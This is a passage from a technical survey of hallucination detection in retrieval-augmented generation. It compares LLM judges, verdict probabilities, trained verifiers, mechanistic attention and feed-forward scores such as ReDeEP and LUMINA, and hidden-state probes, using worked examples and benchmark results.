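The most important part of the prompt is the criterion. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms when asked about factual correctness instead of support. The factual-correctness prompt was also more detailed, so they varied the criterion and the level of detail separately with GPT-5 mini. Adding detailed instructions to the support prompt made no detectable difference, and shortening the factual-correctness prompt did no harm. For grounding, the prompt should therefore state that additions count as unsupported even if they are true. A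 judge asked only whether the answer is "correct" may not flag the free membership.

The same prompt change can affect another model very differently. When Llama-3-8B graded Mistral-7B's answers, the factual-correctness prompt cut its false alarms from 65 to 2 but raised its missed errors from 43 to 117, out of 153. All seven judges in the study had passed a check on simple invented cases, so a few easy examples are not enough to validate a prompt. An operator needs to test it on labeled answers of the kind the judge will grade.

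In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities instead of text, on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure. Questions tailored to each benchmark improved AUROC by only 0.006 over a general template. This only appears to contradict the previous point, because the template already included a paraphrase of each benchmark's definition of the failure, so the criterion stayed roughly the same while the wording changed. Also, only six of the benchmarks concern unsupported claims, and the overall figure could hide a larger effect on those.

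Worked examples and prescribed reasoning steps have a less certain effect. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, asked two models whether a code change supported the review comments that other models had written about it. The judge gave each comment a score from 0 (fully aligned) to 4 (completely misaligned). Four versions of the prompt produced these F1 scores:

| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
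|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Five worked examples added | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Fixed series of reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Cases for and against support, then a decision | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Arguing both sides did better for both models, but the set had only 143 comments, 32 of them unsupported, and gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance. A graded scale also needs a cut-off. On this scale, a score of 1 means most claims are supported, but the paper counts a comment as hallucinated if even one claim is unsupported.

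### Reading the grade

Several tokens can express the same verdict ("Yes", "yes", "YES"), so the full formula for the verdict probability adds them up. Let q(v) be the probability of token v, and let V_yes and V_no be the sets of tokens that express each verdict:

p = Σ_{v ∈ V_yes} q(v) / (Σ_{v ∈ V_yes} q(v) + Σ_{v ∈ V_no} q(v))

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.06 to "yes", 0.50 to "No" and 0.04 to "no", with the remaining 0.10 spread over unrelated tokens. The two forms of "yes" total 0.36 and all four answers total 0.90, so p, the probability of "yes" among those answers, is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. The one-word verdict would be "no".

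Gulati and Wunder measured how much more accurately the probability behind a verdict ranks solutions than the sampled verdict does. Three open models solved problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then graded their own solutions. The table gives the AUROC for both ranking methods.

| Judge | Dataset | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 |
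| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 |

The gains range from 0.145 to 0.291. They are for detecting wrong mathematics answers, not unsupported claims, so their size may differ for grounding. However, one-word verdicts produce ties in any task. Guo and colleagues also recommend keeping the probability, based on benchmarks that include unsupported claims.

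Gulati and Wunder also checked some details that might have distorted the probability. A careless rule for recognizing "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "November", but using exact matches changed AUROC by at most about 0.001. Restricting the calculation to the 20 most probable tokens, as a commercial service might, changed it by less than 0.0001. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and many were exactly equal. Gemma 3's 1,319 GSM8K answers had only 144 different probabilities. Even so, no more than two answers were tied at the cut-off for a 5% review budget in any of the six tests. The ranking near the ends of the scale depends on differences such as 0.9991 against 0.9998, so rounding to two decimals would destroy much of it.

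### Judges that almost never answer "yes"

Rathmayr and colleagues asked four open models whether any part of a RAGTruth answer was unsupported. Qwen2.5 3B almost never answered "yes". With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.239, so it caught fewer than one in five unsupported answers, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones. Its AUROC was 0.661, so its probabilities still contained some information about support that the threshold discarded.

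The remedy for such a judge is to move its threshold. Guo and colleagues set Jev's threshold using ten labeled items per benchmark. This raised F1 on benchmarks where Jev had flagged too few items at a threshold of 0.5, but lowered it by 0.025 on the benchmarks with validated labels. Ten is a small sample, so an operator with more labeled answers should use them.

Changing the threshold can't fix a judge that ranks outputs badly. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.418, which is worse than guessing, and reversing its answers would raise that only to 0.582. Rathmayr and colleagues used one prompt, not tuned for any of the models, and they treat all their judge results as lower bounds on what prompting could achieve. When a judge scores below chance, the obvious next step is to try a different prompt.

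### Polling, claim checkers and trained verifiers

Several well-known designs change the basic judge by repeating it, dividing its work or training it for the task.

| Design | Trained for the task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll | Nothing | Share of repeated verdicts that report a problem |
| RAGAS | Nothing | Share of the answer's statements that the evidence supports |
| RefChecker | Nothing necessarily; the checker can be a trained model | A label for each extracted claim |
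| MiniCheck, AlignScore | A small model that compares a text with a claim | A support score for each pair |
| LettuceDetect | A text encoder that classifies tokens | A probability for each token, and so marked spans |
| Fine-tuned general model | A language model, or a small set of added weights | A verdict and its probability |

ChainPoll asks the same judge to reason and reach a verdict several times. Polling helps when a service doesn't provide token probabilities. It also helps when the judge reasons before it answers, because the probability of its answer reflects only one line of reasoning, and another attempt might reach the opposite verdict. With five polls, the score can take only six values, and if the judge would report a problem half the time, the score's standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/5) = 0.22.

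RAGAS and RefChecker extract claims and then check them. RefChecker writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (membership, is free for, residents), and labels it as entailed, contradicted or neutral. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* describes a more recent pipeline that also links each claim to explicit evidence, so that a reviewer can see why a claim failed. All these designs depend on extraction. If the extractor drops the sentence on membership, no later step will check it.

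MiniCheck and AlignScore do only the checking. Bouke compared them with an entailment model (a classifier of whether one text follows from another) and with a prompted judge of 14 billion parameters that graded each sentence by its verdict probability. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions. The figures are AUROC for sentences, using the better variant of each method:

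| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted 14B judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The general model was the most accurate on all three datasets without any training for the task. MiniCheck, which is far smaller, came close on RAGTruth but seems to need its input in small units. When Rathmayr and colleagues gave a 770-million-parameter version whole RAGTruth answers instead of sentences, its AUROC was 0.663. The two studies used different samples, but a gap this large suggests that operators should split answers before passing them to such a verifier.

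LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's marked words to give each token in an answer a probability of being unsupported. When Rathmayr and colleagues used the highest token probability as the score for the whole answer, the larger version (396 million parameters) had an AUROC of 0.864 overall, 0.897 on data-to-text writing, 0.855 on question answering and 0.746 on summaries. They suggest that shared wording between the record and the answer is informative in data-to-text writing. The test answers come from the same six generators as the training answers and were labeled by the same rules, so LettuceDetect could do worse on an operator's own data.

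Marking spans is much harder for a model without such training. Parchiev and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to tag the unsupported parts of answers in PsiloQA, another dataset with marked spans. Its AUROC was 0.50, and its F1 was zero. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.638, and Qwen3-4B reached 0.758 after training on labeled examples.

The judge was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and fits a small set of added ones. For whole answers, the same kind of training raised the judge's AUROC on RAGTruth's question-answering task from 0.761 to 0.935. The trained model is still a judge because it reads text and gives a verdict, but it now needs labeled data, as a probe does.

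### Position, length and self-preference

Much of the research on bias in judges concerns judges that choose between two answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews this work, which has found that judges can favor answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Not all of these biases carry over to judging whether an answer is grounded.

Position bias in its usual form matters when an operator uses a judge to compare two versions of an assistant. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a pair as a tie if the judge's choices are inconsistent. Another common remedy is to randomize the order of the answers. When the judge grades one answer against evidence, this form of bias can't arise because there is no second answer, but the order of the evidence passages might still affect the grade. An operator can test for this by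 shuffling the passages and grading a sample again.

Direct measurements of length bias in grounding judges are hard to find. Longer answers make more claims and so have more chances to contain an unsupported one, so a judge that flags them more often is not necessarily biased. A better test would add well-supported sentences to an answer and check whether the verdict on the original claims changes. Grading each claim separately should reduce length bias, because each claim is short even when the answer is long.

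Self-preference has been easier to study. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) changed one fact consistently in the passages for each question, for example turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then graded every answer against the original passages and were not told about the change. This allowed a comparison between each model's verdict on its own answer and the other two models' verdicts on the same answer.

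When answers repeated the planted error, judges caught their own model's errors about as often as other judges did. The difference was 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 1.7 points better. But when answers avoided the planted error, judges flagged their own model's work 4.3 points less often. Selvam and Ghosh do not consider this leniency, because their labels covered only the planted error, while judges could flag any error. A human reviewer examined 25 flags counted as false alarms under these labels and found that 22 identified a real error other than the planted one, and none was clearly mistaken.

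But if most of the extra flags are correct, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers is probably missing real errors. The planted errors were clear contradictions, while the others included errors of the kind a generator makes unprompted. For example, one answer credited a US financial regulator with an effect on lease accounting that no passage linked to it. The sample of 25 is too small to settle whether the judge is missing real errors.

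*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that judge models were not lenient toward models from their own family. Its evidence is that each judge agreed least with human experts when grading models from its own provider. But low agreement doesn't show whether a judge was too lenient or too harsh. The judges were also grading legal research against a rubric, rather than checking whether claims were supported.

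Using a judge from a different provider is an easy precaution, and using several judges is a stronger one. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses judges from three model families and measures how far they agree. Agreement between judges can be modest. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave faithfulness scores within 0.1 of each other on 66% of samples, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.42, though the paper calls the scores largely consistent.

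### Additions in long evidence

A judge can confirm a contradiction by finding one conflicting passage, but it can confirm that an answer has added something only by establishing that no passage contains it. Long evidence should make checking for additions harder, because the judge may overlook support that exists or accept a passage on a similar topic as support.

The published results are consistent with this expectation but do not test it directly. The 14B judge in Bouke's comparison was least accurate on RAGBench, which has the longest evidence. But the 1,800-token limit cut off part of the evidence in about a quarter of the RAGBench cases, and RAGBench also differs from the other datasets in subject and answer length. Rathmayr and colleagues used inputs that never exceeded about two-thirds of a 4,096-token limit. Selvam and Ghosh planted only contradictions, so their results provide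 little evidence about how often judges miss additions.

Asking the judge to quote evidence for each claim makes an addition harder to overlook, because the judge must back a verdict of "supported" with a quotation. Software can then confirm that the quoted words occur in the evidence, but a person or another model still has to check that they support the claim. When judges find a contradiction, they seem able to point to the right place. In the study by Selvam and Ghosh, the passage a judge cited was one of the altered ones in at least 94% of cases.

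### Results for recent judges

Many published comparisons use small open models as judges. Stronger judges do better but are far from perfect. Parchiev and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini, without any training for the task, had an AUROC of 0.888 on RAGTruth's question answering, 0.868 on data-to-text writing and 0.820 on summaries. In the planted-error study, F1 ranged from 0.797 to 0.879 across the nine pairings of judge and generator. The judges caught 84.6% of the errors in answers that repeated only the altered fact, but 66.7% in answers that gave both the altered fact and the original one.

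We found no published test that uses the strongest models of late 2026 to judge grounding. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, so an operator who can use one should test it on labeled answers before relying on figures from older judges.

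## Scoring how much a model used its evidence

The mechanistic scores in this section share the hypothesis that an answer is suspect if the model drew little on the evidence and much on what it learned in training. In the library example, the opening hours would come from the passage and the free membership from training. A score that could tell these sources apart would flag the sentence about membership without checking it against the passage.

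### Attention on the evidence

An early method measured only the use of the evidence. When a model writes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the weight on the evidence with the weight on the text that the model had already written:

lookback ratio = A(evidence) / (A(evidence) + A(written))

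Each A is the average weight per token, so a long passage doesn't get a high ratio just because it is long. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its weight on a 200-token passage and 0.40 on 20 tokens the model has written. The averages are 0.003 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.003/0.023 = 0.13, even though most of the weight is on the passage.

Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these over a span of text and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the span was factual, using labels from GPT-4o. On spans that were wholly supported or wholly unsupported, the AUROC was 0.912 for question answering and 0.888 for summaries. When the detector was trained on one task and tested on the other, the AUROC was 0.853 for summaries and 0.820 for question answering. The start and end of each span were marked in advance for these tests. When the detector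 had to classify every stretch of eight tokens instead, the cross-task AUROCs fell to about 0.66.

More attention to the evidence predicted factual text for some heads but the opposite for others, which doesn't match the simplest form of the hypothesis. Both groups helped detect unsupported text. In the transfer from question answering to summaries, the AUROC was 0.754 for the 100 heads with the most positive weights, 0.744 for the 100 with the most negative, and 0.853 for all heads together. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with negative weights keep the text consistent with itself, but they did not test this.

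### ReDeEP's two scores

ReDeEP, the method of Sun and colleagues, measures both sides of the hypothesis. Its External Context Score is meant to capture how much a token draws on the retrieved passage. For each attention head, software takes the 10% of passage tokens with the most attention, averages their final-layer hidden states and compares the average with the final-layer state of the generated token:

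ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖), where e is the mean of x_j over the attended passage tokens j

This is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The Parametric Knowledge Score is meant to capture how much a feed-forward block adds from training. Software applies the logit lens just before and just after the block, which gives two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

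PKS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/M(v))

It is 0 if the block leaves the prediction unchanged, and it grows as the block changes it more.

The suspicion score for a token is a weighted difference, summed over a chosen set of feed-forward blocks F and attention heads A:

H = α Σ_F PKS − β Σ_A ECS

The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

For a small example, take one head, one block and hidden states with only two numbers. The attended passage tokens have final states (4, 2) and (2, 4), so their mean is (3, 3). When the generator writes the "6" in "6 p.m.", its state is (4, 3), and the block raises the probability of "6" from 0.8 to 0.9. When it writes "free", its state is (4, −3), and the block raises the probability of "free" from 0.2 to 0.8. All remaining probability goes to one other token. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the scores are:

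| Token | ECS | PKS | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 − 0.2 × 0.990 = −0.188 |
| "free" | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.193 − 0.2 × 0.141 = 0.165 |

The word "free" is clearly more suspicious. But if the other 19 tokens in the answer each score −0.188, the average is −0.170, so the invented detail raises the answer's score by less than 0.02.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that works on chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it uses attention to find the most relevant chunk of the passage, then uses a separate embedding model (a model that turns text into a vector representing its meaning) to measure how similar the two chunks are. This version is faster than scoring every token and was more accurate on most of their measures.

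### The evidence for ReDeEP's explanation

In an analysis of Llama-2-7B-chat on the RAGTruth training set, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a higher average External Context Score in supported answers than in unsupported ones. Parametric Knowledge Scores in the later layers were higher in unsupported answers.

Sun and colleagues then asked whether the informative heads were copying heads, whose weights tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. They estimated each head's tendency to copy from its weights alone. This estimate correlated at 0.41 with the gap in External Context Score between supported and unsupported answers, and at 0.46 with how well the head's score tracked the labels. Both correlations are moderate, and many informative heads are not strong copiers.

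They changed the 32 strongest copying heads and the five most relevant feed-forward blocks, multiplying the blocks' output by ten. For comparison, they also changed other heads in the same layers and blocks in neighboring layers. Changing the selected components did more damage, which shows that the model needs them to write supported answers, but not that ordinary variation in them causes unsupported answers. A tenfold increase is also probably far outside the blocks' normal range.

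A further experiment bears more directly on the claim. As the model wrote, software checked each token's suspicion score, and when the score passed a threshold, it strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than ordinary ones.

On RAGTruth, the better of the two versions had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. Most of this accuracy came from the External Context Score. For Llama-3-8B, the token version had an AUROC of 0.734 with the External Context Score alone, 0.610 with the Parametric Knowledge Score alone, and 0.752 with both.

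Later tests were less favorable. Dubanowska and colleagues found that pooling tasks with different base rates had raised the figure for Llama-2-7B. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports F1 scores on RAGTruth of 0.630 and 0.612 for the two Llama-2 models, compared with 0.719 and 0.759 in the original paper. On the newer TRIVIA+ benchmark, the scores were 0.535 and 0.531, and 14–22% of the answers could not be scored because their contexts were too long.

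### LUMINA's objections and its alternative

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object that ReDeEP depends on choosing particular heads and layers for each model and dataset. The settings Sun and colleagues report support this. On RAGTruth, the token version used one head and ten feed-forward blocks for Llama-2-7B, two heads and 17 blocks for Llama-2-13B, and three heads and 30 blocks for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers, so nearly all of its blocks counted as "knowledge" blocks, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on a few late blocks.

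The other objection is that no experiment had shown that ReDeEP's scores measure use of the passage or use of learned knowledge, even though they correlate with unsupported answers. Hidden states could be similar because of a shared topic, for instance.

LUMINA measures use of the evidence by changing the evidence. The model reads the same question and answer twice, once with the retrieved document and once with a random one, which requires a second forward pass. If the answer depends on the document, the next-token probabilities should change. Let P be the probabilities with the real document and Q those with the random one. The distance between them is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

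MMD² = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

Each sum runs over pairs of tokens u and v, and k(u,v) = ½(1 + cosine similarity of their embeddings). An embedding is the vector that represents a token. In practice, Yeh and colleagues use only the 100 most probable tokens.

With this choice of k, the formula simplifies. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, and μ_P and μ_Q are the average embeddings under the two sets of probabilities, then

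MMD² = ½ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

The distance therefore depends on how similar the competing tokens are. Suppose the real passage gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, and a random document gives 0.2 and 0.8. The distance would be 0.49 if the embeddings of "6" and "8" had a cosine similarity of 0, and 0.20 if they had a cosine similarity of 0.6. The score may therefore understate the model's use of the passage when the passage shifts probability between similar tokens, such as two numbers.

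To measure use of learned knowledge, LUMINA tracks how late in the stack the model settles on its next token. Let p_l be the logit-lens probability, after layer l, of the token that the model finally ranks first, and p_L its final probability. H_l is the entropy of the lens prediction, which is high when the prediction is spread over many tokens. The information processing rate is

R = Σ l × (1 − min(p_l/p_L, 1)) / Σ (l/H_l), summed over layers 1 to L − 1

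In a four-layer model, suppose the final probability is 0.9 and, for simplicity, the entropy is 1 at every layer. If the lens gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.45 and 0.9 after the first three layers, the numerator is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0 = 1.9, and R = 1.9/6 = 0.32. If the probability rises later, with values of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.45, the numerator is 0.9 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 4.2, and R = 0.70. LUMINA treats the higher rate as a sign that the layers are adding more learned knowledge. Its suspicion score gives the two measures equal weight, so there are no heads or layers to select.

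### Whether LUMINA's scores measure use

To answer their own objection about meaning, Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if the scores are valid. They tested each on four models:

- Use of the evidence should be higher when the model has retrieved documents than when it has none (t-statistics of 73 to 94).
- Use of the evidence should be higher in summarization than in question answering (6 to 28).
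- Use of learned knowledge should be higher without documents than with them (91 to 109).
- Use of learned knowledge should be higher in data-to-text writing than in summarization (8 to 16).

All four held for every model. A t-statistic measures how clearly two averages differ, but it grows with sample size, and each test covered more than 65,000 tokens. A t-statistic of 6.2 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations if 65,000 tokens were split evenly between two tasks. The same calculation gives at least 0.57 for the comparison of answers with and without documents, so that comparison is much stronger evidence. Tokens in the same answer are also not independent, so the t-statistics overstate how certain the differences are.

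The tests are an advance on ReDeEP, but they don't prove that a score is valid. A score could pass all of them while measuring something only related to use of the evidence, such as how predictable the text is. The predictions that compare tasks also rely on assumptions about what each task requires. A score that separates groups of tokens on average may still be wrong about a single claim.

Yeh and colleagues ran both methods on the same RAGTruth answers:

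| Generator | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 |

LUMINA was clearly ahead on the two Llama-2 models and about level on the others. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, where LUMINA had AUROCs of 0.915, 0.917 and 0.990 on three generators, against 0.677, 0.765 and 0.787 for ReDeEP. But this test was small. The published precision and recall figures are consistent with 79 answers per generator, with only 20, 12 and 10 unsupported, so the 0.990 seems to be based on ten unsupported answers. Length-normalized entropy, a simple measure of the generator's uncertainty, had AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.919 on two of the three generators, so part of HalluRAG is easy to solve without measuring use of the evidence.

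GPT-5 sorted 50 unsupported answers that LUMINA had passed, and classed 64% of them as mostly grounded summaries. LUMINA averages over tokens, so the grounded parts of these summaries kept their overall suspicion scores low, as in the ReDeEP example. Among 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 32% to incorrect labels and 24% to poor documents. When a document doesn't contain the answer, a model may correctly reply that it can't answer, but LUMINA can flag that reply because it draws little on the document's content.

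### False citations

Dassen and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to citations. Their method, FACTUM, scores the token for the document number in a citation such as "[Source: 2]". This task differs from detecting unsupported claims, because a true and well-supported sentence can still cite the wrong document.

FACTUM uses four scores. In the formulas, a_j is the attention from the citation token to document token j, h is a final-layer hidden state, and v_attn and v_ffn are the vectors that the attention heads and the feed-forward block add to the residual stream at one layer.

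| Score | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | cos(Σ a_j h_j, h) | Similarity to the attended documents |
| Attention sink use | Attention to the first token of the input | Combining information before citing |
| Parametric force | ‖v_ffn‖ | Size of the feed-forward block's contribution |
| Pathway alignment | cos(v_attn, v_ffn) | Whether the two contributions point the same way |

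The first token gets its own score because many heads put a large share of their attention there, whatever the token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

Dassen and colleagues designed these scores partly in response to ReDeEP. They argue that the logit lens is an unreliable way to measure a feed-forward block's effect, so they measure the size of the block's contribution directly. They also say ReDeEP's External Context Score covers the entire prompt, including the instructions. ReDeEP's published formula restricts the score to the retrieved passage, so this criticism may apply to some implementations but not to the definition.

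A logistic regression on FACTUM's four scores had an AUROC of 0.737 on reports by Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.536 for the same classifier on ReDeEP's two scores. The other comparisons favor FACTUM less. With another type of classifier, FACTUM's scores reached 0.736 and ReDeEP's 0.613, while length-normalized entropy reached 0.671 without a classifier. On Llama-3.2-3B, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.715 with FACTUM's scores and 0.668 with ReDeEP's. FACTUM's precision was low, and only about a third of the citations it flagged for the 8B model were false.

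Parametric force was higher for correct citations than for false ones in both models, which is the opposite of what ReDeEP's explanation would suggest. Dassen and colleagues conclude that learned knowledge can help by confirming what the documents contain. However, no model learns in training which number a document will have in a particular prompt. The feed-forward contribution at the citation number may therefore reflect ordinary processing instead of recalled facts, and the result doesn't show what the same measurement would mean for a word like "free".

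Pathway alignment was less consistent. In the 3B model, it was higher for correct citations. In the 8B model, it was higher for correct citations in the analyses for two classifiers but lower in the analysis for the most accurate classifier. The paper interprets this as a change of strategy in larger models, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two models and the result depends on the classifier.

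### Changing the signal to see if use of the evidence changes

A stronger way to validate a score is to alter the quantity it measures and check whether the model's use of the evidence changes too. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, did this for a new score. The unembedding matrix barely responds to some directions in a hidden state. They call the 5% of directions with the least effect the dark space. Their Dark Matter Ratio is the share of a hidden state's length that lies there:

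DMR = ‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h‖

P_dark keeps only the part of h in the dark space. A higher ratio should mean more use of the evidence.

Researchers gave Qwen3-8B questions with passages that contradicted common knowledge, then shuffled the dark parts of its hidden states between tokens in four layers. On one dataset, NQ-Swap, the share of cases in which the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%. Shuffling a different set of directions that did similar general damage to the model lowered the share only to 81%. Shuffling the dark parts had almost no effect on questions that the model had to answer from memory. The model used the passage more when the dark part was made larger and less when it was made smaller. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%.

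When the shuffling weakened the passage's answer, the remembered answer became more likely, but so did an unrelated answer of the same type, by almost the same amount. This counts against the idea that evidence and memory compete, because the model seemed to fall back on any plausible answer rather than the one it remembered.

DarkLens, their detector, combines this ratio with ReDeEP's Parametric Knowledge Score. They tested it separately on RAGTruth's question-answering and summarization tasks, which avoids the pooling problem:

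| Task and generator | ReDeEP | LUMINA | DarkLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Questions, Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Summaries, Llama-2-13B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Most of these figures are well below the pooled ones, and on summaries all three methods are not far above chance. Many of the differences between methods are also within the variation across test splits (standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08). On questions, the Dark Matter Ratio alone did as well as the full detector, so the parametric half of the hypothesis again added little. Kuleshova and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the dark space affects the use of evidence.

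Other studies suggest that one account may not fit every model. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed ReDeEP's scores on Qwen3-0.6B and again found higher feed-forward scores in unsupported answers, but they did not find the link with copying heads. They instead trained a classifier on the scores from all heads and layers. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), an attention-based score works on clinical summaries with a medically trained model, but with the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, only one way of combining the token scores does meaningfully better than chance.

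Several papers also propose changes to the scores. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps ReDeEP's structure but replaces both measures with estimates of semantic entropy, which is how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning, and reports gains of 3–10%. *TPA* (2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question and the text already written, on the grounds that heavy use of feed-forward blocks does not necessarily mean a statement is unsupported. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) adapts the approach to evidence stored as a graph of linked facts.

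### Using the evidence is not the same as being supported by it

Even a perfect measure of how much a model used its evidence would make mistakes as a detector of unsupported outputs. The library passage shows how:

| Statement | Source | Supported? | What a perfect measure of use would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It closes at 6 p.m." | Passage | Yes | Pass it, correctly |
| "Membership is free" | Training | No | Flag it, correctly |
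| "It has been open for two years" | Passage, misread | No | Pass it, wrongly |
| "It is open on Saturdays" | Training | Yes | Flag it, wrongly |

The passage mentions two years of building work, so the statement that the library has been open for two years uses the evidence but gets it wrong. The RAGTruth answer about 3D ultrasounds has the same fault, because it attaches a range of weeks from the passage to the wrong claim.

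Sun and colleagues found signs that this is common. They checked which part of the passage Llama-2-7B attended to most while writing the unsupported words in its answers. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that part to be the relevant one. They conclude that the model found the information and then lost it before writing, but misreading would explain the figure equally well. In either case, attention to the relevant part of the passage is poor evidence that the passage supports the claim. The check was designed for claims that conflict with the passage, though, and an added claim such as free membership has no relevant part to attend to.

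The opposite error arises when a model states from memory something that the evidence also contains. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied this for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model writes an answer from what it already knows and then attaches a source that happens to agree. By their estimate, the model had not actually relied on the source for up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an added control and found a rate of roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The rate probably varies a good deal with the model and the questions, but both results suggest it is too high to ignore.

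The scores don't all make the same errors, because each measures something slightly different from whether the model used its evidence. LUMINA would tend to flag "It is open on Saturdays" if the model would have written the same thing with a random document. ReDeEP might pass it, since its External Context Score compares hidden states, and the word "Saturday" may have a similar state wherever the model got it. Relying on similarity is also a weakness when the answer contradicts the document. "Open until 8 p.m." is close in meaning to a passage about opening hours, so ReDeEP's chunk version could give it a high External Context Score even though the hour is wrong.

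Some evidence suggests that remembered facts cause ReDeEP few false alarms. Sun and colleagues looked at supported answers that Llama-2-7B could also give without any documents. On average, these had higher External Context Scores and lower Parametric Knowledge Scores than unsupported answers, so already knowing a fact did not generally make the model appear to ignore the passage. This is an average for one model, and ReDeEP could still wrongly flag individual answers.

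These errors limit how accurate any score of this kind can be. Suppose one in seven supported statements comes from memory and one in five unsupported statements comes from misreading the passage. The first rate is from the citation results and the second is a guess. A perfect yes-or-no measure of use would flag 80% of the unsupported statements and pass 86% of the supported ones, for an AUROC of (0.80 + 0.86)/2 = 0.83. To do better, the detector would also have to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the evidence.

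## Training a classifier on hidden states

To build a probe, a researcher collects answers labeled as supported or unsupported, runs them through a model and trains a small classifier to predict each label from the model's hidden states. Unlike mechanistic scores, a probe does not depend on a theory of how unsupported answers arise.

### Early probes for truth and uncertainty

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early probe called SAPLMA. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and ran them through a language model. They trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's hidden state whether a statement was true. They always tested the network on a topic left out of training, so that it couldn't rely on patterns specific to that topic. With the model OPT-6.7b, accuracy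 averaged 71% using the 20th of 32 layers and 64% using the last.

Because the statements came without evidence, SAPLMA predicts truth in the world, not support by a passage.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained probes to predict a model's uncertainty, measured by semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

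H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

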